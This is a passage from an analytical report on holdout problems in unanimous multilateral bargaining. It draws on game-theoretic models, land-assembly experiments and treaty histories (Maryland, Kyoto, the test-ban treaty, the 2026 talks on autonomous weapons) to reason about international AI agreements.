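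C can try to capture that 3.3 by demanding 36.7. The higher demand matters only if C's commitment binds. In a quarter of those cases, both other commitments bind too, so the talks stall and C loses 3.3. In half of them, at least one of the others fails and someone else proposes, so C gains 3.3. In the remaining quarter, C is the proposer and would have got the extra money anyway. C therefore gains on average by raising its demand. A and B can make the same calculation, so the equal demands don't last.

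The three parties can instead end up demanding 45.5 each, or 136 in total. They then reach agreement only in rounds where at least two of the three commitments fail, which happens half the time. The delay reduces the agreement's average value from 100 to about 91. C can't gain by lowering its demand alone. To allow a deal when one other party is also bound, C would have to cut its demand to 27.3, which is no more than it expects to get by waiting.

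The loss can be much larger. If each commitment has an 80% chance of binding, the parties can end up demanding 68 each. Only about one round in ten then succeeds, and the agreement is worth about 54 on average.

Firmer commitments can also make moderate demands stable, because each party has less reason to bet that the others will back down. With three parties, this requires each commitment to have at least a 63% chance of binding. By Miettinen and Vanberg's formula, the figure rises to 82% with five parties and 92% with ten. But it remains possible for everyone to make an extreme demand, at any level of firmness and with any number of parties.

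Meeting more often might help. If rounds are very close together, commitments have little time to fail between them, and moderate demands become stable. But the parties may still settle into extreme demands, in which case they may practically never agree.

Under majority voting, extreme demands no longer help the party making them. If A is proposing and needs only one other vote, it can win B's vote and leave C out. B and C therefore compete to be included by lowering their demands, until neither asks for more than it could expect by waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg find that every rule short of unanimity leads to immediate agreement, even one that requires all members but one, and they call unanimity "uniquely inefficient".

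The majority outcome is quick but very unequal. With the same 10% loss per round of delay, the proposer gets 70, its partner gets 30 and the third party gets nothing. In practice a majority could also impose a loss on the third party, rather than just exclude it from a gain, and Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that their model omits such external costs. They suggest that the European Union could consider an all-but-one rule, which would threaten minorities less than its current qualified majority. They also cite a 2020 survey by Nicole Koenig, in which only six member states favoured wider use of qualified majority voting.

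An all-but-one rule would help the EU because EU decisions bind even the members that vote against them, whereas C could refuse to join a treaty.

### Voting no to look reluctant

Miettinen and Vanberg assume that every party knows what the others stand to gain. In real talks, a government usually knows better than anyone else how much failure would hurt it. In *Legislative bargaining with private information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) show how this private knowledge gives a government another reason to refuse a deal.

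In their game, A can make up to two proposals for dividing 100 among itself, B and C. In one numerical example, B and C each have a disagreement payoff, which is what they get if the talks fail. Each one's payoff is equally likely to be 10 or 40 and is known only to itself. If A's first proposal fails, the talks have a 50% chance of collapsing. Otherwise A makes a final proposal. An agreement is always worth making, because B and C would get at most 80 between them without one.

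Under unanimity, A's best opening proposal is to offer either B or C 40, which that party will certainly accept, and to offer the other less. Suppose C gets the lower offer and refuses it. A takes this as a sign that failure would not hurt C much. If there is a second round, A therefore offers C 40 and B only 10, which B accepts half the time.

C can therefore gain by refusing an offer even if its disagreement payoff is really 10. It would get 10 if the talks collapsed at once and have an even chance of 40 or 10 if they continued, which averages 17.5 overall. So A has to offer C at least 17.5, although C would be better off with 11 than with no agreement. If C's disagreement payoff is 40, C refuses 17.5. The first proposal therefore fails half the time, and the talks end without agreement 37.5% of the time.

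The offer C will accept also depends on what it expects B to do. If B is certain to accept, C's acceptance completes the agreement, so it doesn't matter that C has revealed how little it would take. If B accepts only when its own disagreement payoff is low, C could reveal this and still see the proposal fail. A would then have to offer C 40 to be sure of C's vote.

Under majority rule, A needs only one of B and C. It offers B 20 and C nothing, and B accepts even if its disagreement payoff is 40. If B refused, there would be a 50% chance of collapse, which would give B 40, and a 50% chance that A would win C's vote and leave B with nothing, so B would again get 20 on average. Voting no would only make B look harder to satisfy. Similarly, a state that pretends to doubt the dangers of AI could get a better offer if the others need its signature, but be left out if they don't.

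Piazolo and Vanberg's game also shows why B and C might defend unanimity. Under majority rule, C gets nothing, although it would have received at least 10 if the negotiation had failed. B may get 20, when failure would have given it 40. Under unanimity, neither can get less than its disagreement payoff. Piazolo and Vanberg find that the responders prefer unanimity in most cases, while the proposer prefers majority rule.

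Unanimity does not always cause delay in this game. If the two possible disagreement payoffs are 10 and 30, A offers B and C 30 each, and they accept immediately. This is worse for A, which may be giving 30 to a responder whose disagreement payoff is only 10. Majority rule also leads to more breakdowns than unanimity in a narrow range of cases, mainly when failure is worth almost nothing to one type of responder and a first refusal almost always ends the talks.

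### When the group is large

Buchanan and Tullock were inconsistent about whether a large group would ever agree unanimously. In one chapter they thought it almost impossible, but in another they expected rational people to agree eventually, because everyone has a reason to keep talking while there is still something to gain.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, give a reason to doubt the more hopeful view. They consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each party alone knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes. They prove that if the parties' values are independent of one another, the chance of an efficient yes approaches zero as the group grows, under very mild conditions. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

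Suppose joining an agreement costs each party either 10 or 40, with equal odds, and the agreement is worth 30 per party to its organiser. The average cost is 25, so an agreement among many parties is very likely to be worth making. But the organiser can't rely on asking the parties what joining would cost them, because they would all say 40, which is more than the organiser can afford to pay everyone.

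With fixed offers, the most it can do is offer 40 to two-thirds of the parties and 10 to the rest. If there are three parties, one gets the low offer and accepts it half the time. If there are 30, ten get the low offer, and the chance that all ten accept is 1 in 1,024. A cleverer scheme might do better, but Mailath and Postlewaite's result implies that its chance of success would also fall towards zero as parties were added.

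The organiser would not have this problem if the agreement were worth more than 40 per party, because it could pay everyone the higher amount. A small group also has a much better chance of agreeing. An agreement that needs three states is far from the limit that Mailath and Postlewaite describe. The test-ban treaty, which needs 44 ratifications, is much closer to it.

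## What do experiments and land markets show?

Bargaining models usually assume that people look several moves ahead and care only about their own payoff. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers, often students, to play buyers and landowners. Experiments also let researchers tell which refusals to sell are strategic, because the researchers set what each plot is worth to its owner. In real land markets, outsiders can rarely observe that value, as Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues point out in *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, so an owner who refuses a good price may be bluffing or may just love the house.

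### Buying land in the laboratory

Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, ran six versions of a game in which a deal needs several people's consent. They varied the bargaining procedure, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Holding out was common under every procedure, and on average it was profitable. When the game allowed several rounds, nearly every deal eventually went through. Both sides made tougher opening demands when they had several rounds, and milder ones when delay cost them money.

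In the urban sprawl study, a buyer faced one to four sellers and earned less when there were more of them. Delay costs reduced holdout, as Miceli and Segerson's model predicts, but both sides still ended up with less money.

Most laboratory deals succeed. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reports an average failure rate of 9.8% in earlier experiments, with a range from 0% to 59.4%. Its own experiment was harder on the buyer, who needed plots from four owners and had up to five rounds to buy them. In each round, the buyer sent offers to all the remaining owners at once. Each extra round cut the buyer's earnings by five percentage points but cost the owners nothing. Purchases were final, so a buyer who ended up with three plots had to resell them at the ordinary market price, usually at a loss.

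Assembling the plots was worthwhile in 24 of the 30 negotiations, but buyers completed it in only 12. Almost half of the owners (48.3%) refused an offer that was better than keeping their plot. In a quarter of the worthwhile cases, the buyer gave up early. Buyers lost money in 19 of the 30 negotiations and kept only 5.5% of the total gains.

That is close to the 6.25% that an organiser keeps in the halving model after paying four parties in turn. But the match is probably a coincidence, because these buyers approached all four owners at once. They did badly largely because of heavy losses on assemblies they never finished.

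*Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) gave the buyer an easier task. There were only two owners, the buyer paid neither unless both sold, and each round of delay cost everyone 5% of their earnings. Even so, buyers failed in 9 of the 32 worthwhile negotiations, and those 32 took 3.75 rounds on average. The failure rate was 28%, compared with 50% in the experiment with four owners, but the two experiments also differed in who paid for delay and whether purchases were final, so the number of owners may not explain the difference.

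Owners caused less of the trouble than one might expect. About 23% of them turned down a price that would have left them better off. Buyers erred more often, since in 60% of cases their last offer was below the amount that would have given them the highest expected profit. In four of the nine failures, no owner had held out. Winn and McCarter describe the low offers as holdout by buyers. That description may be a little harsh, since their benchmark comes from a one-round model and owners must have accepted some of the low offers. Still, in treaty talks too, an organiser that complains of a holdout may simply have offered too little.

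Owners can also refuse to sell because they expect to gain from a development next door. In the experiments in *Land-Assembly and Externalities*, a completed project raised the value of neighbouring plots that had not been sold. Fewer assemblies succeeded when the buyer could not afford to compensate owners for giving up that gain. When the surplus was large enough to cover this compensation, owners' prices included about 65% of the gain, and the success rate recovered. The buyer had to pay these owners as if they were holdouts, even though they were partly free riders.

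### Do late sellers earn more?

In the running example, C gets twice as much as B if A's payments are final, but half as much as B if the payments depend on both signing. Swope, Schmitt and colleagues (2010) tested this pattern with one buyer and two sellers in *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem*. They varied whether the buyer bargained with the sellers together or in turn, and whether a sale depended on both sellers agreeing.

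The last seller did not earn more. Only the first seller ever had an advantage, and that was when purchases were final, the case in which theory predicts an advantage for the second. Most sellers also said they would rather go first. As predicted, final purchases led to more delay and more failed deals, and sellers bargained harder when the buyer dealt with them in turn. The test was narrow. Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in the published version that it had only two sellers, that everyone knew the values, and that there was no penalty for delay.

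One possible explanation is that the second seller has an advantage only if the buyer ignores money already spent. A buyer with a fixed budget in mind might pay the first seller generously and then refuse to spend much more. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

Holding out for longer is different from being last in a fixed queue, and it does seem to benefit sellers. The result from Cadigan and colleagues supports this, and Winn and McCarter found that buyers' average offer rose from 58.6 points at the start of the talks to 69.5 at the end. Sellers may also care about who goes last. In *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac (2012) let a buyer and four sellers exchange messages for up to 12 minutes. When the sellers discussed a joint strategy, most of their messages were about the order in which they would sell, particularly who would be last.

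So the evidence that irrevocable payments endanger a deal is better than the evidence that the last party will take half of it.

### Compulsory purchase and taxes on refusal

In another version of Winn and McCarter's experiment, the buyer could force a sale, and the two sides then competed over the price by spending points. The price was 40 points if the buyer won and 60 if the seller won, and each side's chance of winning was its share of the total spending. In theory, each side should have spent 5 points. On average, buyers spent 15.7 and sellers spent 15.9, which together is more than the 20-point difference in price.

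Compulsory purchase cut delay losses from 15.0% to 1.9% of the total value available, including the plots' value to their owners. But litigation consumed 13.7%, slightly more than the shorter delay saved. Another 3.0% was lost because some plots went to buyers who valued them less than the owners did. In total, participants lost 18.6% with compulsory purchase and 18.1% without it. In the final version, Winn and McCarter (2017), these totals are 19.4% and 18.8%.

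Forced sales look better on a measure that counts only the value participants could have lost. They captured 69.4% of that value with forced sales and 46% without. Winn and McCarter discount this comparison because the worst possible outcome is much worse when both sides can spend nearly everything on litigation.

Giving the buyer a substitute plot worked better. When the buyer could switch to a plot worth 80% as much, the share of owners refusing profitable offers fell from 22.6% to 6.7%, about as low as the 4.3% under compulsory purchase. Negotiations took an average of 2.7 rounds instead of 4.2, and the total loss fell to 11.5%.

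Compulsory purchase also brought little benefit in an earlier experiment by Kitchens and Roomets, which DeSantis and colleagues describe. Buyers negotiated with four sellers in turn. Some buyers could force a sale for a fixed court fee, while others made offers that depended on completing the assembly. Total gains differed by only 1.5% between the two groups.

DeSantis and colleagues tried using taxes instead. Under their first scheme, revealed assessment, an owner who refuses an offer pays property tax on the amount offered. With a 10% tax, an owner who refuses 135,000 for a plot assessed at 100,000 owes 13,500 rather than 10,000.

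Under the second scheme, declared assessment, each owner declares a price, must sell to any buyer who will pay it, and pays a tax that rises with it. The tax is designed so that owners do best by declaring what their plot is worth to them. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 40% chance of a sale and considers raising the price by 1. The increase would bring in 0.40 on average, so the government sets the extra tax at 0.40. The two cancel out, and the only remaining effect is a lower chance of selling. That hurts the owner if the price is already above what the plot is worth to them, and helps if it is below.

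| | No special tax | Revealed assessment | Declared assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile assemblies completed | 50% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Owners who held out | 48.3% | 51.7% | 94.2% |
| Available gains realised | 41.1% | 50.2% | 92.3% |
| Buyer's share of those gains | 5.5% | about two-thirds | about two-thirds |

Neither tax made owners less likely to hold out. Revealed assessment roughly halved the amount they held out for, which encouraged buyers to keep going, but the increase in total gains was too small to be statistically reliable. Declared assessment did much better overall, although nearly every owner overstated the plot's value. It did better partly because a computer replaced the buyer and the game lasted only one round, so nobody could give up or delay. DeSantis and colleagues attribute 46.7% of the improvement in gains to the absence of delay.

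Declared assessment also has a loophole. If the owners jointly declare prices so high that no buyer will pay them, the chance of a sale falls to zero and so does the tax. Only one of the 30 groups noticed this. Professional negotiators would probably find it sooner.

A newer approach, the refund bonus, pays people who accept an offer if too few others accept it. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which owners chose whether to accept an offer that would take effect only if enough of them did. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups with it reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without it.

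### Voting rules and conversation

Experiments on voting rules mostly use a game like Miettinen and Vanberg's, but without the binding demands. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared majority rule with unanimity. Individuals were more likely to vote no under unanimity, which makes proposals fail more often than the need for extra votes alone would. This supports Buchanan and Tullock's view that people bargain harder when nobody can replace them.

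In a later experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity again caused more delay, but contrary to what they expected, its effect was no stronger in large groups than in small ones.

Majority rule can increase the total gains from a land sale but leave outvoted owners worse off. In *Efficiency and Property Rights in Land Assembly*, Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro (2016) put people in groups of nine owners. Each owner had a preset share of whatever price the buyer offered, and counted as agreeing if that share covered the value they had announced for their plot. The groups realised 45% of the available gains when all nine had to agree and 98% when five were enough. Under the five-owner rule, some owners had to sell for less than their plots were worth to them,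 and their losses came to about 7% of the available gains.

Requiring eight of the nine produced only 15%, worse than unanimity. This counts against the all-but-one rule that Miettinen and Vanberg suggest for the European Union. Grossman and colleagues think the randomly drawn values were unrepresentative, but they had predicted 33% even with those values.

In another version, the owners learned their values first, and no sale could happen unless all nine opted in. The gains then fell from 98% to 42% under the five-vote rule, and from 45% to 8% under unanimity. This version is closer to a treaty, which states can refuse to join.

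Majority rule is also less harsh in the laboratory than in theory, because real proposers take less for themselves than theory predicts. Agranov and Tergiman, in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, call this one of the most robust findings in the field.

Most of those earlier experiments did not let people talk. Agranov and Tergiman allowed free conversation before each proposal and found that, under majority rule, proposers took a much larger share. Conversation let the other members undercut each other for a place in the winning coalition.

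In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, Agranov and Tergiman (2018) found that when agreements had to be unanimous, letting people talk eliminated the inefficiency that appeared when they couldn't. A unanimous agreement needs every member, so nobody has a reason to offer to take less than the others to be included. Members can use the conversation to find a division that all of them will accept.

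People may also be more honest when they talk directly. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* reports experimental evidence that making people reluctant to lie to an identifiable person can help with holdouts. But Collins and Isaac found that holdout could reliably cause large losses even when participants could message one another throughout. In the declared-assessment experiment, owners used their chat to coordinate on high prices. Private talks among required parties could therefore leave the organiser worse off, even if a conversation that included everyone would help.

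Groups can also agree too quickly. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, studied groups whose surplus might grow if they waited. In theory, such groups may settle too early under majority rule but never under unanimity rule, and the experiment supported both predictions.

### Prices in a real land market

Field data come from people with much more at stake. Cunningham (2013) used Seattle property records to identify plots that developers had combined, then looked up what each had sold for beforehand. Land bought for a successful assembly cost 18% more than similar plots in the same neighbourhood and year.

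The premium was larger for plots that were a smaller part of the site, as one would expect if each owner's leverage comes from being able to block the project. If two owners each get an extra 10, that is 10% on a plot worth 100 but 50% on a plot worth 20. Plots near the centre of a site may also have sold for more than those at the edge, perhaps because a developer can more easily redraw the plans to leave out an edge plot.

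The share of the surplus that owners get from an 18% premium depends on how much assembly raises the land's value. If the value rises 20%, they get nearly all of the surplus, but if it doubles, they get less than a fifth. The premium is also an average over the plots in an assembly, so it doesn't show whether the last owner to sell got the most.

Failed assemblies are missing from these data because Cunningham could identify only the plots that developers eventually combined. If an owner demands three times the market price and the developer gives up, there is no combined plot to find. The same is true if a developer never starts a project for fear of holdouts. The premium therefore probably understates what owners ask for, and it doesn't measure how often their demands stop a project. Purchases through secret agents would lower the premium further. But developers may choose plots with advantages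 that the records don't show, in which case some of the 18% has nothing to do with holdouts.

### What carries over to states

Failure rates in experiments are a poor guide to how often governments will fail to agree. Participants in the DeSantis experiment earned about $24 on average, and the talks ended after at most five rounds. Governments have far more at stake and can keep talking for years. The researchers also kept moving people into new groups so that nobody could reward or punish earlier behaviour, whereas governments remember how others treated them. That memory could discourage a holdout that fears retaliation, or encourage one that wants a reputation for toughness.

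A volunteer also decides alone, while a government may need the consent of its parliament, armed forces and coalition partners, any of which could hold out too. Winn and McCarter called the plots "inputs" to keep feelings about land out of the experiment, but states have strong feelings about sovereignty and inspections, so some will refuse terms that a student playing for points would accept.

Comparisons within an experiment are more useful, especially when the researchers changed only one thing and the result fits a plausible incentive. A required party should be weaker when there is an alternative to it, whether the prize is $20 or a treaty. Paying for a deal that might still collapse should be risky for a government as well as for a student. Compulsory purchase and taxes on refused offers are much harder to apply to AI agreements, because they need an authority that can enforce them.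 Even payments that depend on everyone agreeing are easier in the laboratory, where software carries out every contract.

The land experiments also leave out the possibility that a holdout improves its position during the delay, which could matter a great deal for AI. The plot an owner refuses to sell has a fixed value, but a state that refuses to sign can use the time to build data centres, which may raise its own disagreement payoff and lower everyone else's.

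## What happened when earlier agreements needed everyone?

Governments have held out for years, sometimes over agreements that nearly everyone else wanted, while the volunteers in these experiments could hold out for a few rounds at most. We can't observe how the same negotiations would have gone under a different rule, but in most of these cases other parties had the same veto or the same complaint as the holdout. Comparing the holdout with those parties gives some idea of how much its position was worth.

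### Maryland and the Articles of Confederation

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, could take effect only once all thirteen states had ratified them. The Continental Congress sent them to the states in November 1777, during the war with Britain. Twelve legislatures had approved them by February 1779, but Maryland held out for two more years.

Maryland's complaint was about land. Virginia and several other states claimed territory far to the west under their colonial charters, while Maryland had a fixed western border. Maryland's legislators feared that Virginia would sell its western land to pay its war debts, keep its taxes low and draw people away from Maryland. They wanted Congress to hold the land for all the states, since all of them were fighting for it. Some leading Maryland politicians had also invested in companies that bought land north of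 the Ohio River directly from Native American nations, and Virginia did not recognise those purchases.

The ratification rule required Maryland's consent. Congress had been running the war without a constitution since 1775. In 1779 Connecticut and Virginia authorised their delegates to form a union without Maryland, but Congress did not take up the idea.

The states with western claims gave way first. New York offered to surrender its claims in early 1780. That autumn Congress asked the other states with claims to do the same, and promised to use the land for the common benefit and form new states from it. On 2 January 1781 Virginia's assembly voted to give up its claims northwest of the Ohio. A month later Maryland's legislature agreed to ratify, and its delegates signed on 1 March.

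Virginia had made a *conditional commitment*, a promise that binds only once specified others have made it too. Its offer depended on all thirteen states ratifying, so Maryland could not get the concession without joining. Virginia also insisted that Congress treat the private purchases from Native Americans as void, which would have ruined the Maryland investors. Congress disputed some of these terms, and Virginia did not transfer the land until 1784, so Maryland had only Virginia's promise when it ratified.

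Another explanation is that the war pressured Maryland into ratifying. British ships were raiding the Chesapeake, and in the first week of January 1781 Benedict Arnold, by then a British general, captured Richmond. Maryland's leaders asked the French minister, the Chevalier de La Luzerne, for warships, and he responded by urging them to ratify. The ratifying act supports this explanation. In it, the legislators mentioned reports that Maryland's refusal was encouraging the enemy, and that France thought ratification would help the common cause. They did not mention Virginia's offer, and they declared that Maryland was keeping its claim to a share of the western land.

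Virginia's vote and the raid on Richmond came within days of each other, so timing can't show which one led Maryland to ratify. But a large British fleet had sailed up the Chesapeake in 1777 and Maryland still had not ratified, so military danger alone was probably not enough. The danger also gave Virginia a reason to make its offer, since failure would now do both states more harm. Maryland's gain was probably the land offer, and the war explains why it accepted a promise instead of waiting for the deed.

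Maryland's being last explains little about the terms. New Jersey and Delaware had no western claims either, and they ratified in 1778 and 1779 despite similar complaints. Virginia gave the western land to Congress rather than to Maryland, so Maryland ended up with the same interest in it as the states that had signed earlier. In the running example, by contrast, C gets twice as much as B. Maryland's veto did matter, though, since Virginia would have had less reason to give way once all thirteen states had signed.

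The Articles also required every state to approve any amendment. In 1781 Congress asked for the power to tax imports so it could pay its debts. Rhode Island's assembly unanimously rejected the plan the following year, which was enough to defeat it, and nobody found terms the assembly would accept.

### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed 55 countries to ratify, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. At first no single country had a veto. Even the United States had produced only 36.1% of those emissions, which left 63.9% among the others.

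That changed in March 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. The remaining countries could now lose only 8.9 percentage points before they fell below the threshold.

| Party | Share of 1990 emissions | Share left without this party and the US |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% | 39.7% |
| Russia | 17.4% | 46.5% |
| Japan | 8.5% | 55.4% |
| Canada | 3.3% | 60.6% |
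| Australia | 2.1% | 61.8% |

Only the EU and Russia could each have stopped the protocol alone, and the EU was its main supporter and in effect its organiser. Japan could not quite have stopped it alone, but it could have done so together with Canada or Australia.

Russia first asked for forest credits. The protocol let countries count some of the carbon their managed forests absorbed, up to a limit for each country. In Bonn in July 2001, negotiators set Russia's limit at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia said this was too low, and at Marrakesh in November negotiators raised it to 33 million, equivalent to about 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Japan and Canada had also won large allowances in Bonn, of 13 million and 12 million tonnes of carbon.

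Russia could ask for more credits because the other countries needed it, and Japan and Canada could do so because together they could block the protocol. Russia can't have won these credits by being last, because hardly any industrialised country had ratified by then. The credits were probably worth less to Russia than they appear. Its emissions had fallen about a third below their 1990 level when its industry collapsed, while its target let it emit as much as in 1990. It already had a huge surplus of permits to sell, and the United States, the likely main buyer, had left.

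Russia could use the credits only if the protocol took effect, but accepting them did not commit it to ratify. The EU, Japan and Canada ratified in 2002, which brought the total to about 44%, and Australia refused. The protocol could then take effect only if Russia ratified or the United States reversed its decision not to.

Russia also wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and needed the EU to agree to its terms of entry. The EU had objected to Russia's low domestic gas prices, which it considered a subsidy to Russian industry. In May 2004 they signed a deal letting Russia raise those prices gradually and keep Gazprom's monopoly on gas exports. President Vladimir Putin said the EU had met Russia halfway, which would help Russia's attitude to the Kyoto Protocol, and that Russia would speed up ratification. The lower house of parliament approved the protocol in October by 334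 votes to 73, and it took effect in February 2005. Russia did not enter the WTO until 2012.

This looks like an informal exchange of ratification for a trade agreement, since the timing and Putin's remarks make it hard to believe that the two decisions were unrelated. But the EU wanted a trade agreement for its own reasons and might have offered similar terms anyway. Russian officials were also divided. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against the protocol, arguing that it would choke economic growth, so some of the delay may have come from that dispute rather than from a plan to win better terms.

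If Russia did win concessions for ratifying in 2004, being last helps explain why. Japan and Canada had ratified two years earlier and could no longer threaten to stay out, so Russia was the only one left for the EU to win over. The EU also signed the trade deal five months before Russia's parliament voted, so it risked Russia taking the deal and still refusing to ratify. But the EU had leverage too, because Russia needed its approval to join the WTO.

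The 55% rule made Russia's ratification essential, even though Russia didn't have to cut its emissions. But the protocol could take effect without the United States, whose absence mattered far more for the climate.

### The test-ban treaty and its list of 44

American ratification would have brought the Kyoto Protocol into force just as Russia's did. The nuclear test-ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states it names ratify it, so no other state can substitute for a holdout.

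Negotiators drew up the list using a formula that included every state that had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had a nuclear power or research reactor, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their main aim was to include eight states: the five recognised nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons or could soon build them. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing while those three could still test. The formula covered all eight without singling any of them out, but it also gave a veto to countries like Bangladesh and Colombia, which had a research reactor and no weapons programme.

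India saw the clause as an attempt to coerce it, and its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would not sign then or later. Under sanctions after its 1998 tests, India softened its position. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the UN that India did not want to delay the treaty's entry into force, and Indian and American officials held long talks about both an Indian signature and an end to the sanctions.

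In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, which left the United States with much less standing to ask India to sign. In 2008 the United States and other nuclear suppliers opened civil nuclear trade to India without requiring it to sign. India promised only to continue its voluntary pause in testing. India may therefore have been willing to sign in return for something after 1998, even if no offer would have persuaded it in 1996.

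Of the nine missing states, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified. The ninth, Russia, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. Its withdrawal shows that a required party can recover its veto until the agreement takes effect.

With nine states still to ratify, no single ratification would bring the treaty into force, so it is hard for any of them to sell its own. Paying Egypt, for example, would achieve nothing until the other eight had ratified too. Under the halving model, an organiser that paid all nine in turn, each on ratification, would keep 1/512 of the surplus, or about 0.2%. Each missing state can also easily excuse its delay by pointing to the others, as China can while the United States has not ratified.

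In November 1996, without waiting for the missing states, the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build the monitoring network. The planned network has 337 facilities, including seismic stations, underwater microphones, detectors for very low-frequency sound, and air samplers that pick up radioactive particles. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996 but have carried out only about ten since, counting simultaneous explosions as one test.

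Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing by 1992, and France and China stopped shortly before the treaty opened for signature. The treaty may have helped to preserve restraint that had already begun.

The treaty cannot take effect without the missing ratifications, and until it does, no member can demand an on-site inspection of a suspicious event. The network can still detect a distant explosion without the consent of the state that caused it, but inspectors need a legal right to enter. The holdouts have therefore prevented the inspections that could settle an ambiguous case.

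### Autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments can add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, to this 1980 treaty. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They adopted their most recent protocol in 2003, Magnus Løvold writes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a binding treaty, but he gives the most detailed public account of the talks.

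At a review conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The United States, Russia and India were among those opposed, and the Americans suggested a voluntary code of conduct instead. The conference agreed only that experts should meet for ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch representative, whose country chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in the speech *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (Netherlands and You). The wording let supporters prepare a treaty text while opponents denied that they had agreed to a treaty.

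Russia's objections in 2024 were about procedure, particularly where to hold the talks. That December the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Russia voted against, along with Belarus and North Korea, and argued that the subject belonged in the Geneva talks, where it had a veto.

Support for a treaty kept growing. According to Automated Decision Research, 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and a year later the number had passed 70. Løvold reports that in October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. By the middle of the November review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding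 rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The governments that wanted a treaty differed mainly over speed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

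Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, Stanciuc adds. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany would have accepted an unspecified "international instrument". Yet in October both had joined 48 other states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

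Russia opposed negotiations of any kind. On the first day, 16 November, it stalled the conference with a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. It blocked the agenda and kept out observers, including the EU, so the other governments continued informally to get around its veto, according to Stanciuc. On the last day, it repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

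Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
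| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, with a group of government experts to report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

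The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC 2026). But the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ministry's view is reasonable, because the experts' task has moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument. The United States also accepted two years of work instead of the five it had asked for. Progress is still very slow, and any party can use its veto again in 2028.

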